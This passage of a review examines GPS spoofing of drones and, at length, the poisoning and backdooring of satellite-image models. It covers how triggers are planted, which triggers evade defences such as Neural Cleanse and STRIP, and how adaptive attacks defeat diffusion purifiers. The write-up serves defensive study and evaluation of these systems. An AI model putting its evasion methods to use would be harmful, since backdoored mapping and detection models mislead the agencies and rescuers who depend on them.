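Airliners can fall back on their crews and older equipment. Nick Careen of IATA, the airlines' trade association, says that GPS signal losses have risen by 60% since 2023 and wants countries to keep their ground-based radio beacons until there is an equally robust replacement. In *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, he adds that there is "no single technical fix". Fourteen European states similarly call for new land-based radio navigation systems for shipping in *The growing risks to maritime safety* (2026).

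Harding reports that shipping companies near the Strait of Hormuz have been retraining crews in traditional navigation. Ivana-Maria Carrioni-Burnett, a sea captain who chairs the Royal Institute of Navigation's maritime group, argues that retraining cannot solve the problem while so many of a ship's other systems rely on its satellite receivers. The institute's study found that radar, radios and even ships' clocks often depend on GNSS without needing it for their main purpose. A drone has no navigator on board, so it depends even more on how its designers connected its sensors.

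Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software adds up these measurements to estimate how far the drone has moved. Radio interference has no effect on them. Their weakness is that small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error a causes a position error of

½at²

after time t. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position is 18 metres out after one minute and 1,800 metres out after ten. Better sensors drift more slowly but usually cost more and weigh more.

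An inertial sensor can track a drone's position through a short loss of signal or reveal a sudden jump to a false position. It offers much less protection against a false position that moves slowly away from the true one, because the difference may look like the sensor's own drift. If the software keeps using GPS to correct that drift, it may gradually accept the false position as correct.

A camera can correct the drift without a radio signal. Software compares the view below the drone with a stored map or satellite image and takes the position from the best match. A distinctive road junction may fix the position to within a few metres. Open water and uniform forest provide few landmarks, and rows of similar houses can produce a convincing match in the wrong street. Darkness, fog or smoke can hide the ground.

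Visual matching also assumes that the ground still looks as it does on the map. Snow, bare winter trees and new construction can weaken the match. After a flood or a wildfire, the landmarks may be gone just when rescuers most need the drone. Over the damaged area, the software may give no position if it accepts only strong matches, or a wrong position if it accepts weak ones.

The software often searches only near the last known position, to save time and avoid distant lookalikes. If that position came from a spoofed signal, the true location may lie outside the search area. The stored map can also contain errors, because it usually comes from satellite or aerial images. If those images were 50 metres out of place, even a perfect match would give the drone's position with the same 50-metre error.

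## Can the training data of satellite-image models be poisoned?

Researchers have poisoned the training data of satellite-image models in experiments. In the main study, they altered a tenth of the training images, and the resulting models mislabelled about nine in ten of the targeted pixels. At least one of the attacks barely changed results on ordinary images. But nobody has shown how an outsider could alter a tenth of a large public archive.

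### Who could change a training set?

A model learns from images paired with labels, and the two often come from different sources. The images may come from a public archive, such as that of Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, and the labels from paid annotators, official maps or OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers draw and edit. For a study of road quality, *Deep Learning from Space* (Brewer, 2022) took labels from a phone app that recorded how rough the roads were.

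Developers of satellite models also tend to start from a network someone else has trained on other images. Brewer explains that training a large network from scratch can take too much computing power. Xu and colleagues write that good labels take a lot of time and work to produce, so researchers often use other people's data sets or even finished models.

| Source | Example | Who could alter it |
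|---|---|---|
| Public image archive | Sentinel-2 images | An intruder at the archive, or anyone who republishes a changed copy |
| Volunteered map | Building outlines from OpenStreetMap | Any registered contributor |
| Hired labels | Land-use categories that annotators choose by eye | An annotator, or someone with access to the labelling software |
| Field measurements | Road roughness from a phone | Whoever carries the phone |
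| Downloaded model | A network trained on other images | The publisher, or someone who takes over the publisher's account |
| Outsourced training | A finished model from a contractor | The contractor |

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, a 2024 survey, distinguishes attackers who can alter only the training data from those who train the model for someone else. A dishonest contractor can test the model before delivery and keep adjusting it until the backdoor works and the results on ordinary images look right. A volunteer who edits a map has to guess how a future developer will use it to train a model.

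A satellite operator's digital signature would not cover a label that someone else adds later in a separate file.

### Lower accuracy or a hidden trigger

Some poisoning makes a model less accurate overall. If someone swaps training labels at random, a flood-mapping model may make more errors everywhere, and the developer can discover this by testing the model on trusted images. The same test would miss a backdoor unless the trusted images happened to contain the trigger.

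Xu and colleagues describe the difference with two error rates. Let R₁ be the share of ordinary images that the model labels wrongly, and R₂ the share of images with the trigger that do not receive the attacker's chosen label. General poisoning raises R₁. Someone planting a backdoor wants both rates to be low, and so tries to minimise

R₁ + λR₂,

where λ sets how much the backdoor matters compared with ordinary accuracy. A developer who measures only R₁ learns nothing about R₂. Xu and colleagues add a third term for the chance that somebody notices the altered images.

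Testing can favour a poisoned model over a clean one if the test images come from the same corrupted source. Suppose a tenth of the test images contain the backdoor's trigger and have false labels. A model with the backdoor will give those false labels and be marked correct, while a clean model that identifies the images correctly will be marked wrong.

### A tenth of the training images

*Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* (Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of poisoning at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Their models labelled every pixel of satellite images of Atlanta, Jacksonville and Omaha as ground, foliage, building, water or elevated road. The attacker could alter the training data but knew nothing about the model's design or how the developers would train it.

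The team poisoned 10% of the training images in three ways. Two attacks added a small black line or square and relabelled all the foliage in those images as building. They were meant to make the model map trees as buildings when the same shape was added to a new image. The third attack changed no labels. It replaced buildings with a picture of foliage, which the team compares to rooftop gardens, so that the model would learn to classify that foliage as building wherever it appeared.

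The table shows the percentage of targeted pixels that received the attacker's label.

| Input to the model | Line | Square | Foliage texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared only | 92.1 | 92.8 | 88.9 |
| Colour only | 92.4 | 93.1 | 90.5 |
| Both, combined at the start | 93.2 | 93.2 | 90.1 |
| Both, combined later | 93.7 | 92.8 | 91.1 |

The foliage attack was the hardest to notice. On unaltered images, the poisoned models' overlap with the correct map was within 0.6 percentage points of the clean models' overlap.

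Models poisoned with the black shapes appeared to do about eight points better than the clean ones on unaltered images. Bishoff and colleagues say a victim would think the model had improved. But false labels are unlikely to improve a map, and the team doesn't explain the gain, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable. The foliage attack is therefore better evidence that a poisoned model can look normal.

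The team says the foliage attack could be carried out physically, but did it only on image files. The training set had 21,776 image tiles, each covering a few hundred metres of city. A physical attack would have required putting foliage on the roofs shown in almost 2,200 of those tiles before the satellite passed over.

### Does adding infrared make a model easier to poison?

Bishoff and colleagues conclude that combining colour with infrared improves accuracy but reduces resistance to poisoning. Their results give little support to this conclusion. The two combined models were easier to attack than the colour-only model in four of six comparisons and harder in the other two, and the largest gap was 1.3 percentage points.

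Gaps this small could be due to chance, because training the same network twice gives slightly different models. The team trained the clean colour model five times and found that its pixel accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They reported no such figure for attack success, which depends on fewer pixels and could vary more. If it had a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two single runs would have one of

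√2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.7 points,

and one gap of 1.3 points among six comparisons would not be surprising.

The results do show that infrared gave no useful protection against someone who can edit every band of the training files.

### How much does the attacker need to control?

*Susceptibility & defense of satellite image-trained convolutional networks to backdoor attacks* (Brewer, Lin and Runfola, 2022) is the first backdoor study on satellite images. Attack success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on which classes the attacker chose. A high success rate for one pair of classes may therefore be a poor predictor for other pairs.

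Later studies assumed attackers with different capabilities. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, 2022) blended a faint trigger into whole images and changed their labels. Islam, Wu and colleagues (*Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, 2024) assumed that a small company or local government hires a dishonest contractor to train its model. Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (*Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, 2023) kept every label correct and placed patterns only where they could plausibly lie on the ground.

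| Study | What the attacker could do | Share poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dräger and colleagues | Alter images and labels | 30% | Four classifiers mislabelled 67–98% of scenes with the trigger |
| Lanier and colleagues | Add patterns to images with true labels | 1–30% | Accuracy fell by at most 11% of its normal value |
| Bishoff and colleagues | Alter images and, in two attacks, labels | 10% | 89–94% of targeted pixels received the chosen label |
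| Islam and colleagues | Control the whole training process | 10% | 99–100% of images with the trigger received the chosen label |

Dräger and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave any wrong label, not just one the attacker had chosen. Their more effective trigger reduced accuracy on clean images by at most 3.4 percentage points.

To hide buildings from a model, Lanier and colleagues added patterns to training images that contained no buildings. They hoped the model would learn to associate the patterns with empty land, and then placed the patterns on roofs in the test images. They call the result "a very weak attack". The largest effect came with only 1% of the images poisoned, and one version at that level slightly improved accuracy, so some of the differences may be noise.

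They suggest three reasons for the failure. The model may not have been accurate enough to learn the association, and the pattern varied too much from image to image. The model could also classify the empty scenes correctly without the pattern, so learning it would have done little to reduce training error. If that last explanation is right, the successful attacks depend largely on false labels, because a model can fit a false label only by using the trigger.

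The results for segmentation also conflict. In Dräger and colleagues' tests of older attacks with visible triggers, models mislabeled only 9% to 42% of pixels, including those they would have gotten wrong anyway. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, also reports low success for the early type of attack that Bishoff and colleagues adapted, yet Bishoff and colleagues' versions succeeded more than 90% of the time. They may have done better because they tried to change the model's output only for foliage, while Dräger and colleagues tried to change it for every class at once, or because they had far more training images. Nobody has tested either explanation.

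Poisoning can affect more than image models. Xu and colleagues describe a backdoor in software that decides where a group of drones should process its data. The backdoor reduced the performance of those decisions by about half.

### The attacker has to come back

Someone could conceivably activate the square backdoor in the Pacific Northwest study by laying a black square 15 to 35 metres wide on the ground, though the team did not try this.

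Some triggers could not exist on the ground, so an attacker would have to edit the image file to add them. In one version of their attack, Islam and colleagues placed a bright square in six of Sentinel-2's 13 bands. No painted surface could reproduce this trigger, because the ground looks black in one of those bands whatever its colour.

An attacker who can edit an image before the model processes it could use an ordinary adversarial example instead of poisoning the training data. A backdoor is still attractive because the same trigger works on many images and the attacker needs no copy of the finished model. However, the attacker must break in a second time to add the trigger, perhaps years after poisoning the data, and the developer may retrain or replace the model in between.

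### Is a 10% share realistic?

In a small data set, 10% is only a few images. The usual training portion of UC Merced is half the data set, or 1,050 images, so even the 30% in Dräger and colleagues' study was only 315. BigEarthNet, a widely used collection of Sentinel-2 images, has about 590,000, so 10% would be 59,000. An outsider would probably have to break into the server that holds the collection or persuade people to download an altered copy.

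An attacker may need to poison far less than 10% of the training data, however. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) replaced a tenth of the images in one class of ordinary photographs, which was at most about 2.5% of the whole training set. The attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time for several combinations of model and trigger. Nobody has established the smallest share that would work on a large satellite collection.

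Poisoning a larger share of the training set also makes the attack easier to notice, because it can lower accuracy on clean images. In one of Dräger and colleagues' tests with a very faint trigger, that accuracy was about 92% with 10% of the training set poisoned and about 63% with 40% poisoned.

The size of the archive matters less if the developer uses only part of it. A team that maps buildings in one rural district may take its labels from a part of OpenStreetMap where a single volunteer drew most of the outlines. That volunteer would control far more than 10% of the labels, but only in that district. Most people who draw buildings there won't know that anyone plans to train a model on their outlines.

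Bishoff and colleagues consider poisoning one of the more practical attacks, because researchers commonly download data from unregulated sources. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes how an attacker could upload corrupted data to a shared hub, where a developer might download it and unknowingly poison a model by training on it. This is plausible for a small collection with an unknown publisher, but much less so for an official archive that many institutions copy and compare.

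None of these studies documents a real case of someone deliberately poisoning a satellite-image model. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since the owner of a model with a successful backdoor would have no reason to look for it. For now, the case for concern rests on laboratory results and on how easily data is shared.

### Vandals, mistakes and poisoners

People do falsify maps that volunteers edit. In 2018, an antisemitic name for New York City appeared in Snapchat and other apps after a vandal renamed the city in OpenStreetMap. The apps got their maps from a company that used OpenStreetMap data. The vandal wanted people to see the insult, whereas someone planting a backdoor would want the edit to go unnoticed. But the case shows that a false edit can spread to other organisations' copies of the data and may remain there after the original is corrected.

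Map vandalism enters a training set only if a developer copies the map before someone repairs it. Even then, a false street name has no effect on a model that learns only the shapes of buildings. Deleting a thousand houses from the map could make such a model worse, even if the vandal doesn't know the model exists.

Honest labelling mistakes are probably a bigger everyday problem than deliberate poisoning. A building's outline may sit a few metres from its roof because two images do not line up, or a map may still show a house that a flood destroyed. Such errors can follow a pattern, so a pattern alone does not prove intent. If all the mislabelled images also contain the same odd mark, deliberate tampering is a much better explanation.

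Models can also acquire weaknesses from correctly labelled data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, call these "natural Trojans". Their example is a model that learns to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows contain grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut without touching the training data, and an investigator may struggle to tell it from a planted backdoor.

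### Foundation models and shared embeddings

A foundation model is a large network trained on very broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Several organisations now publish such models for satellite images, and some also publish embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each place. Google's AlphaEarth Foundations, for example, reduces a year of observations of each 10-metre square to 64 numbers. A user can train a simple crop classifier on these numbers without handling any images.

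A backdoor in a shared model could affect everyone who builds on it, but there is very little evidence from 2025 and 2026. There appears to be no published test of a backdoor in a geospatial foundation model or in shared embeddings. The satellite backdoor studies cited in *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) all date from 2022 and 2023.

The closest recent work, the 2025 paper *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, concerns ordinary video. It assumes that an attacker takes a public model, trains it further on altered videos and publishes the result, which costs far less than building the original. Providers often release a model's parameters but not its training videos, so users have no data to audit. Users of a satellite model released this way would have the same problem, but it is unknown whether the backdoor would survive adaptation to a new satellite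 task.

Embeddings would be even harder to inspect, because someone who receives only the 64 numbers cannot test the model on altered images or retrain it. The user could check the final crop map against visits to the fields, which might reveal general poisoning but would miss a trigger that doesn't appear in the checked area.

### Checking the data

Source records show who supplied each image and label. If a contributor later proves dishonest, a developer can use the records to find which models to retrain. Like signatures, the records do not show that the data are true. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* notes that ordinary data-security practice does not fully cover poisoning. The closest measure in one set of data-security guidelines is to watch for gradual changes in the data.

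Label audits are a more direct check. If a share p of the labels is false and an auditor inspects n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10% of the labels are false, an auditor who checks 29 randomly chosen images has a 95% chance of drawing at least one false label. For the same chance, the auditor needs 299 images if 1% of the labels are false, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. An attack that needs to falsify 10% of the labels should therefore be easy to find, provided that the auditor can recognise a false label. Foliage labelled as a building is obvious in a sharp aerial photograph, but a wrong crop type may be hard to recognise in a 10-metre pixel.

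The auditor also has to decide whether false labels are mistakes or tampering, since a few are normal in a collection where 5% of the labels are wrong by accident. Checking labels would not have caught Lanier and colleagues' attack, because its labels were all true, although someone might have noticed the patterns.

Activation clustering looks for suspicious training images by comparing the model's internal responses to them. Images with a trigger may form a separate group within their class. Brewer and colleagues tested this method and another that searches for triggers, and found both generally ineffective on satellite data.

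### Searching the model for a trigger

A trigger search takes the finished model and, for each label, looks for the smallest change that would make the model give that label to almost any image. In a clean model that change is usually large, so a label that needs only a tiny one may have a backdoor.

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. Reese and colleagues report that trigger searches were arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Looking for statistical oddities in a model's parameters was faster but worked much less well on large models. Methods that worked on one kind of data often failed on another.

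Islam and colleagues' results suggest that satellite data is one of the difficult cases for backdoor defences. They trained models with triggers of nine sizes and tested eight defences. Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger search, found the backdoor in five of nine tests on one type of network but missed it in most tests on the other three types. Four other detection methods together succeeded in six of 36 tests. The team tested the remaining three defences with the trigger in every band, and again with it in only the six bands that most influenced the model's prediction of the chosen label.

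| Defence | Method | Successes, all 13 bands | Successes, six bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Disturbs each new image and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| GangSweep | Trains a second network to reconstruct the trigger | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes little-used parts of the network, then trains it further | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Islam and colleagues explain that defences made for photographs often rely on the trigger affecting every channel. When the trigger occupied only some bands, the one that Neural Cleanse reconstructed was much larger and looked like one reconstructed from a clean model. They write in the abstract that no method could defend against this version. That overstates the results, because STRIP succeeded three times.

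STRIP's results also vary erratically with trigger size. With the trigger in every band, STRIP let through none of the poisoned images at one trigger size and 44.7% at another, then almost none when the trigger was one pixel larger. Differences between training runs may explain some of this variation, so the exact figures matter less than STRIP's overall tendency to fail.

### Training the backdoor away

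A developer who cannot find a trigger may still be able to weaken its effect by training the model further on trusted data. Truong and colleagues did this with a clean dataset about a quarter the size of the poisoned one. A few rounds of training greatly reduced the success of most backdoors without lowering accuracy on images without a trigger. But one type of network, NasNet, still gave the attacker's label almost 20% of the time when a square trigger was present.

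Those tests used photographs of flowers and everyday objects. Fine-pruning, which also involves further training, failed in every test that Islam and colleagues ran on satellite images. The researchers also tried to remove backdoors by retraining the model on correctly labelled clean images with reconstructed triggers added. This cannot remove a backdoor whose trigger has been reconstructed wrongly. When the real trigger occupied the six important bands, the attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time for eight of the nine trigger sizes after retraining with Neural Cleanse's reconstructions.

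Plain further training on a trusted dataset is the simplest of the methods and had the best results on photographs, but none of these satellite studies reports testing it. A small agency that downloaded its data or hired a contractor may also not have a trusted dataset.

Reese and colleagues regard completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem, because some of it may remain in the model after treatment. They recommend combining checks on data and models with monitoring after deployment. For a developer with a trusted archive and strong reason to suspect a backdoor, discarding the model and training a new one is safer than repairing it.

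## Which defences inside the model hold up?

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images, has the best record among the defences tested on Earth-observation data. But many attacks succeed against it, and it protects mainly against the kind of image change used in training. Most other defences either fail once the attacker knows about them or have never been tested against an attacker who does.

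A strong defence must withstand an adaptive attack, which is a test attack designed with full knowledge of the defence. It must also keep the model accurate on clean data and run on the available hardware, which on a satellite may be a single small chip.

The first condition rules out the most defences. An attack designed for an undefended model may fail against a new defence only because it wasn't designed to beat that defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises one team for testing an improved defence only with the attack that had broken the previous version.

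*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured how much less a defence helps when the attacker has allowed for it, using AI agents that read web pages as images. When software compressed each attacked image as a JPEG, the agents' accuracy was about 40%, but it fell to 8% when the attacker had allowed for the compression. When the software added random noise instead, accuracy fell from 40% to 12% once the attacker had allowed for the noise. The drop in FogFool's success under heavy JPEG compression is therefore weak evidence that compression protects satellite images.

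The 13-band cloud detector passed an adaptive test, but only against patterns limited to paint. The forgery detectors were not tested on forgeries designed to evade them, and most of the defences against backdoors failed on satellite data.

### Adversarial training

During ordinary training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce its loss on the training images. Adversarial training adds a step. For each image x with correct label y, software first looks for the small change δ that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed image. In symbols, the developer minimises the average of

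max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y).

Adversarial training is several times slower than ordinary training because the search for adversarial examples has to be repeated whenever the parameters change. It adds no separate component to the finished model for an attacker to bypass, so an ordinary white-box attack is already adaptive.

In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained three radar networks, then attacked them with changes of up to 8/255 per value. On MSTAR, the US military's images of vehicles, one network correctly classified 97.6% of clean images and 75.7% of attacked ones, and another classified 94.8% and 83.8%. On radar images of ships, the three networks were only 45% to 55% accurate before any attack and 39% to 42% during one. The team tested only adversarially trained networks, so the results do not show how much the training helped.

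Adversarial training often needs a larger network, which can be a problem on a satellite. Wickramasinghe and colleagues removed less useful parts of their networks and stored the parameters less precisely. On a chip comparable to those built for spacecraft, one network's time per image fell from 17.4 to 3.3 milliseconds, while its accuracy under attack fell from 75.7% to 70.8%.

Adversarial training does not protect a model against every kind of attack. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, a radar model trained against changes to pixels could not withstand simulated reflectors added to the scene. A model trained on simulated reflectors resisted them better, even when the number of reflectors changed. A developer therefore has to guess what an attacker will be able to alter.

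Hyperspectral results depend heavily on the scene and on the test. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network adversarially on each of their four data sets. The table shows the network's accuracy on each data set, for clean images and under three attacks.

| Data set | Clean (%) | CW (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | 97.1 | 90.5 | 75.3 | 72.9 |
| Salinas | 87.2 | 86.7 | 86.4 | not reported |
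| Houston | 92.5 | 83.9 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| Washington | 88.1 | 80.3 | 77.9 | 77.8 |

The Houston model would have looked secure if Zhang and colleagues had tested it only with the CW attack. They also tried a version of adversarial training that other researchers had developed for optical and radar images. On Houston, it raised accuracy on clean data to 95.8%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was only 3.6%, so a method that suits one sensor may fail on another.

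Adversarial training also helped the six hyperspectral networks already designed to be robust. Accuracy under PGD attack rose by 1 to 20 percentage points in all 24 combinations of network and scene, and accuracy on clean data never fell by more than 1.7 points. On the Salinas scene, the weakest network still classified only 15% of the attacked data correctly.

### Defending a car detector with few images

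An operator who watches one street or car park may have only a few hundred labelled images. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial training was unstable and gave bad results with so few images. Their own defence, also called ARMOR (unrelated to the radar system of the same name), trains the detector in three phases. Developers first train it on ordinary images of the site. They then train it on images in which they have blacked out everything except the cars and put patches of random colours on the roofs. Finally, they mix the original images back in so that the detector doesn't learn to treat anything that isn't black as a car.

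The team used the side-street footage from Du and colleagues' patch trial, with 780 images for training and 63 for testing. The table shows each detector's average confidence in detecting the cars.

| Detector | No patch | Random patch | Patch made for the undefended detector | Patch made with knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the site | 0.96 | about 0.8–0.9 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
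| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The team also tried JPEG compression, randomised smoothing and software that finds and covers patches. In the hardest test, the detector's confidence fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, even though the patch was designed against the detector without the added defence.

ARMOR comes closer to meeting all three conditions than the other detector defences. The most damaging of the five attack variants tested lowered average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual detection threshold of 0.5, so the detector would probably miss the car in many frames. Average confidence was 0.75 with printed patches on real cars, but those patches were designed without knowledge of the defence.

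ARMOR also lowered confidence on images with motion blur and no patch, from 0.95 after ordinary training to 0.65. A fast-moving drone produces this kind of image. All the side-street images came from a single camera, so the detector had already been trained on the scene used in the test.

### Cleaning the image first

Purification tries to remove an attack before the image reaches the model. Its main attraction is that the developer doesn't have to retrain the model or know what kind of attack to expect. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, built such a defence, called UAD-RS, for overhead images. It works in three steps:

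1. Software adds random noise to the image, to drown out the attacker's changes.
2. A diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic images, removes the noise a little at a time.
3. The ordinary classifier or segmentation model processes the result.

Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys image detail. UAD-RS therefore tries 12 noise levels on 100 attacked images and chooses the one at which the classifier's internal responses look most like its responses to clean images.

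The team tested UAD-RS against seven attacks on two collections of scenes (UCM and AID) and two sets of images for mapping (Vaihingen and Zurich). The table shows the percentage of images or pixels labelled correctly for some of the CW attack tests.

| Data set | Model | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, then purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | ResNet-18 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 66.9 |
| AID | ResNet-18 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
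| Vaihingen | PSPNet | 83.6 | 59.2 | 77.8 |
| Zurich | PSPNet | 75.8 | 56.6 | 67.0 |
| Zurich | U-Net | 75.3 | 33.5 | 64.4 |

UAD-RS did less well against the attacks that Xu and Ghamisi designed to transfer between models. On AID, DenseNet-121 reached 59% accuracy on purified images from the CW attack but only 32% on those from one of the transferable attacks. In one Zurich test, purification lowered PSPNet's accuracy from 54.9% to 53.1%.

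UAD-RS usually beat three earlier methods. However, the Zurich figures for one of them, TGDN, are identical to its Vaihingen figures and include an accuracy higher than the model reached on clean Zurich images. This looks like a copying error, so the Zurich comparison with TGDN is unreliable.

The team did not test UAD-RS against an adaptive attack. The white-box attacks targeted only the classifiers and segmentation models, without calculating how a change to the input would pass through the purifier. The recovered accuracy may therefore be much higher than it would be against an attacker who accounted for the purifier.

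The purifier also needs training on the type of image it will clean. On AID, a purifier trained on UCM gave accuracy 3 to 21 percentage points lower than one trained on AID. Very bright pixels, as in the Zurich images, can lead to uneven cleaning. Because every image needs many rounds of noise removal, purification takes longer than the simpler methods and would be hard to run on a satellite.

### Why purification looked stronger than it was

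Research on ordinary photographs shows how far an adaptive attack can lower such results. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) trace successive tests of DiffPure, an early diffusion purifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Its developers reported 70.6% accuracy under attack. Two later groups used better attacks and measured about 46%. Another test fixed the purifier's random numbers so that the attacker could calculate its exact response, and accuracy fell to 16.8%.

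The purifier's randomness had hidden much of its weakness. A purifier adds different noise on each run, so a gradient calculated on one run is partly wrong for the next. Liu and Wei found that this randomness caused about 170 times as much variation in the purifier's output as small changes to the input did.

They also found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, increasing the distance from about 1.1 to 3.6. They therefore rejected the usual explanation that purification works by moving an attacked image back towards the original. However, the purifier did pull slightly different versions of an image closer together when the random numbers were fixed, which accounts for the protection that remained.

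Researchers disagree about how to treat randomness in these tests. If an attacker cannot predict the random numbers, the outcome would be closer to the 46% result. The 16.8% result better measures the purifier's own contribution, and it is safer for planning if the random numbers could leak or the attacker can try many times.

Keeping a diffusion purifier secret may not help much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that an attack designed against one purifier also worked against others of the same family. The attack took about 2.3 minutes per image.

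Newer purifiers may be better. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a fixed purifier, which lowers accuracy on clean images to 86%. But the attack in that test only approximated the purifier's gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) notes that purifiers are particularly weak when the attacker calculates gradients accurately, which takes a lot of memory. Tests that approximate the gradient to save memory can therefore make a defence seem stronger than it is.

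### What a certificate guarantees

None of the results so far rules out a better attack. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated size can alter the model's answer, so it rules out any successful attack within that limit.

The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the guarantee for any classifier, including very large networks. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the procedure and extends it to maps:

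1. Software makes many copies of the image and adds fresh random noise of strength σ to each.
2. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.
3. The software calculates p, a cautious lower estimate of the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label.
4. If p is not above one half, the system gives no answer. Otherwise it reports a certified radius

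R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. The answer cannot change as long as √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) is smaller than R.

Suppose the image has 256 by 256 pixels in three bands, with values from 0 to 1, and the noise has a strength of 0.25. The classifier labels 998 of 1,000 noisy copies "forest". This gives more than 99% confidence that p is at least 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

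The answer is therefore guaranteed to stay the same if an attacker changes a single value by up to 0.58, more than half its range. If the attacker changes all 196,608 values equally, the guarantee holds only up to 0.58 ÷ 443 ≈ 0.0013 per value, a third of one step on the 8-bit scale. The common budget of 2/255 on every value gives a total change of about 3.5, six times the certified radius, so an attack of that size might succeed. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. If the model labels a car park "forest", the certificate protects that wrong label.

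Stronger noise would increase the radius if the votes stayed the same, but it also makes the classifier less accurate. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several studies that found this trade-off to be inherent in the method. Running the classifier 1,000 times is another obstacle, because the compressed radar network that takes 3.3 milliseconds per image would need 3.3 seconds.

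With more bands, the same radius would allow a smaller change in each value. With 200 bands, a radius of 0.58 would allow each value to change by only about 0.04 of an 8-bit step if all values changed equally. Variants of smoothing that allow larger changes in some directions than in others might suit sensors whose bands have different noise levels. Researchers have certified models that analyse medical images, for example in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), but there appear to be no published certificates for models that analyse multispectral, hyperspectral or radar images.

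This kind of certificate also doesn't suit patches, which make large changes in a small area. In the side-street tests by Wang and colleagues, the smoothed detector's confidence fell to 0.46 when the roof carried only a random pattern.

### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain, passing a doubtful image to a person. *SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this when mapping burn scars, floods and landslides. The system checks whether the landscape resembles places in the original training data, whether the foundation model's summary of the image is unusual, and whether several copies of the mapping model give different results. A short decision tree combines these checks, so an analyst can see why the system rejected an image.

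Of the burn-scar maps, 33% fell below the team's quality threshold. Keeping only the half that the system rated most reliable cut this failure rate to 9%. The same step cut the rate from 21% to 11% for floods and from 53% to 43% for landslides. Checking only for disagreement between models did about as well on floods and slightly better on landslides, so the extra signals mainly helped with burn scars. The landslide test had only 68 images.

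Nobody tried to deceive SHRUG-FM in these tests. An attacker could look for a change that makes the map wrong while all the signals stay normal. An attacker could also make many images look unfamiliar, so that analysts would have to check them all and genuine alerts would arrive late.

Abstention can fail even without an attacker. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders with simulated cloud and other disturbances. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models remained so confident that an abstention rule based on confidence kept nearly every answer. Combining several models did not solve the problem.

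For radar, *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) used a network that estimates its own uncertainty. The network flagged more than 80% of attacked MSTAR images and fewer than 20% of genuine ones. At rates near those limits, most warnings would be false if attacks were rare, as with the forgery detectors. Detection would probably get worse against an attacker who searched for changes that mislead the network without raising its uncertainty estimate.

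### Weather and sensor faults

A model can handle cloud and faulty sensors well and still be easy to attack, because an attacker can choose the change that does the most damage. In the side-street tests, Wang and colleagues found that adding simulated weather to the training images raised the detector's confidence from 0.89 to 0.96 on clean images, but only from 0.11 to 0.14 against a patch designed with knowledge of the detector.

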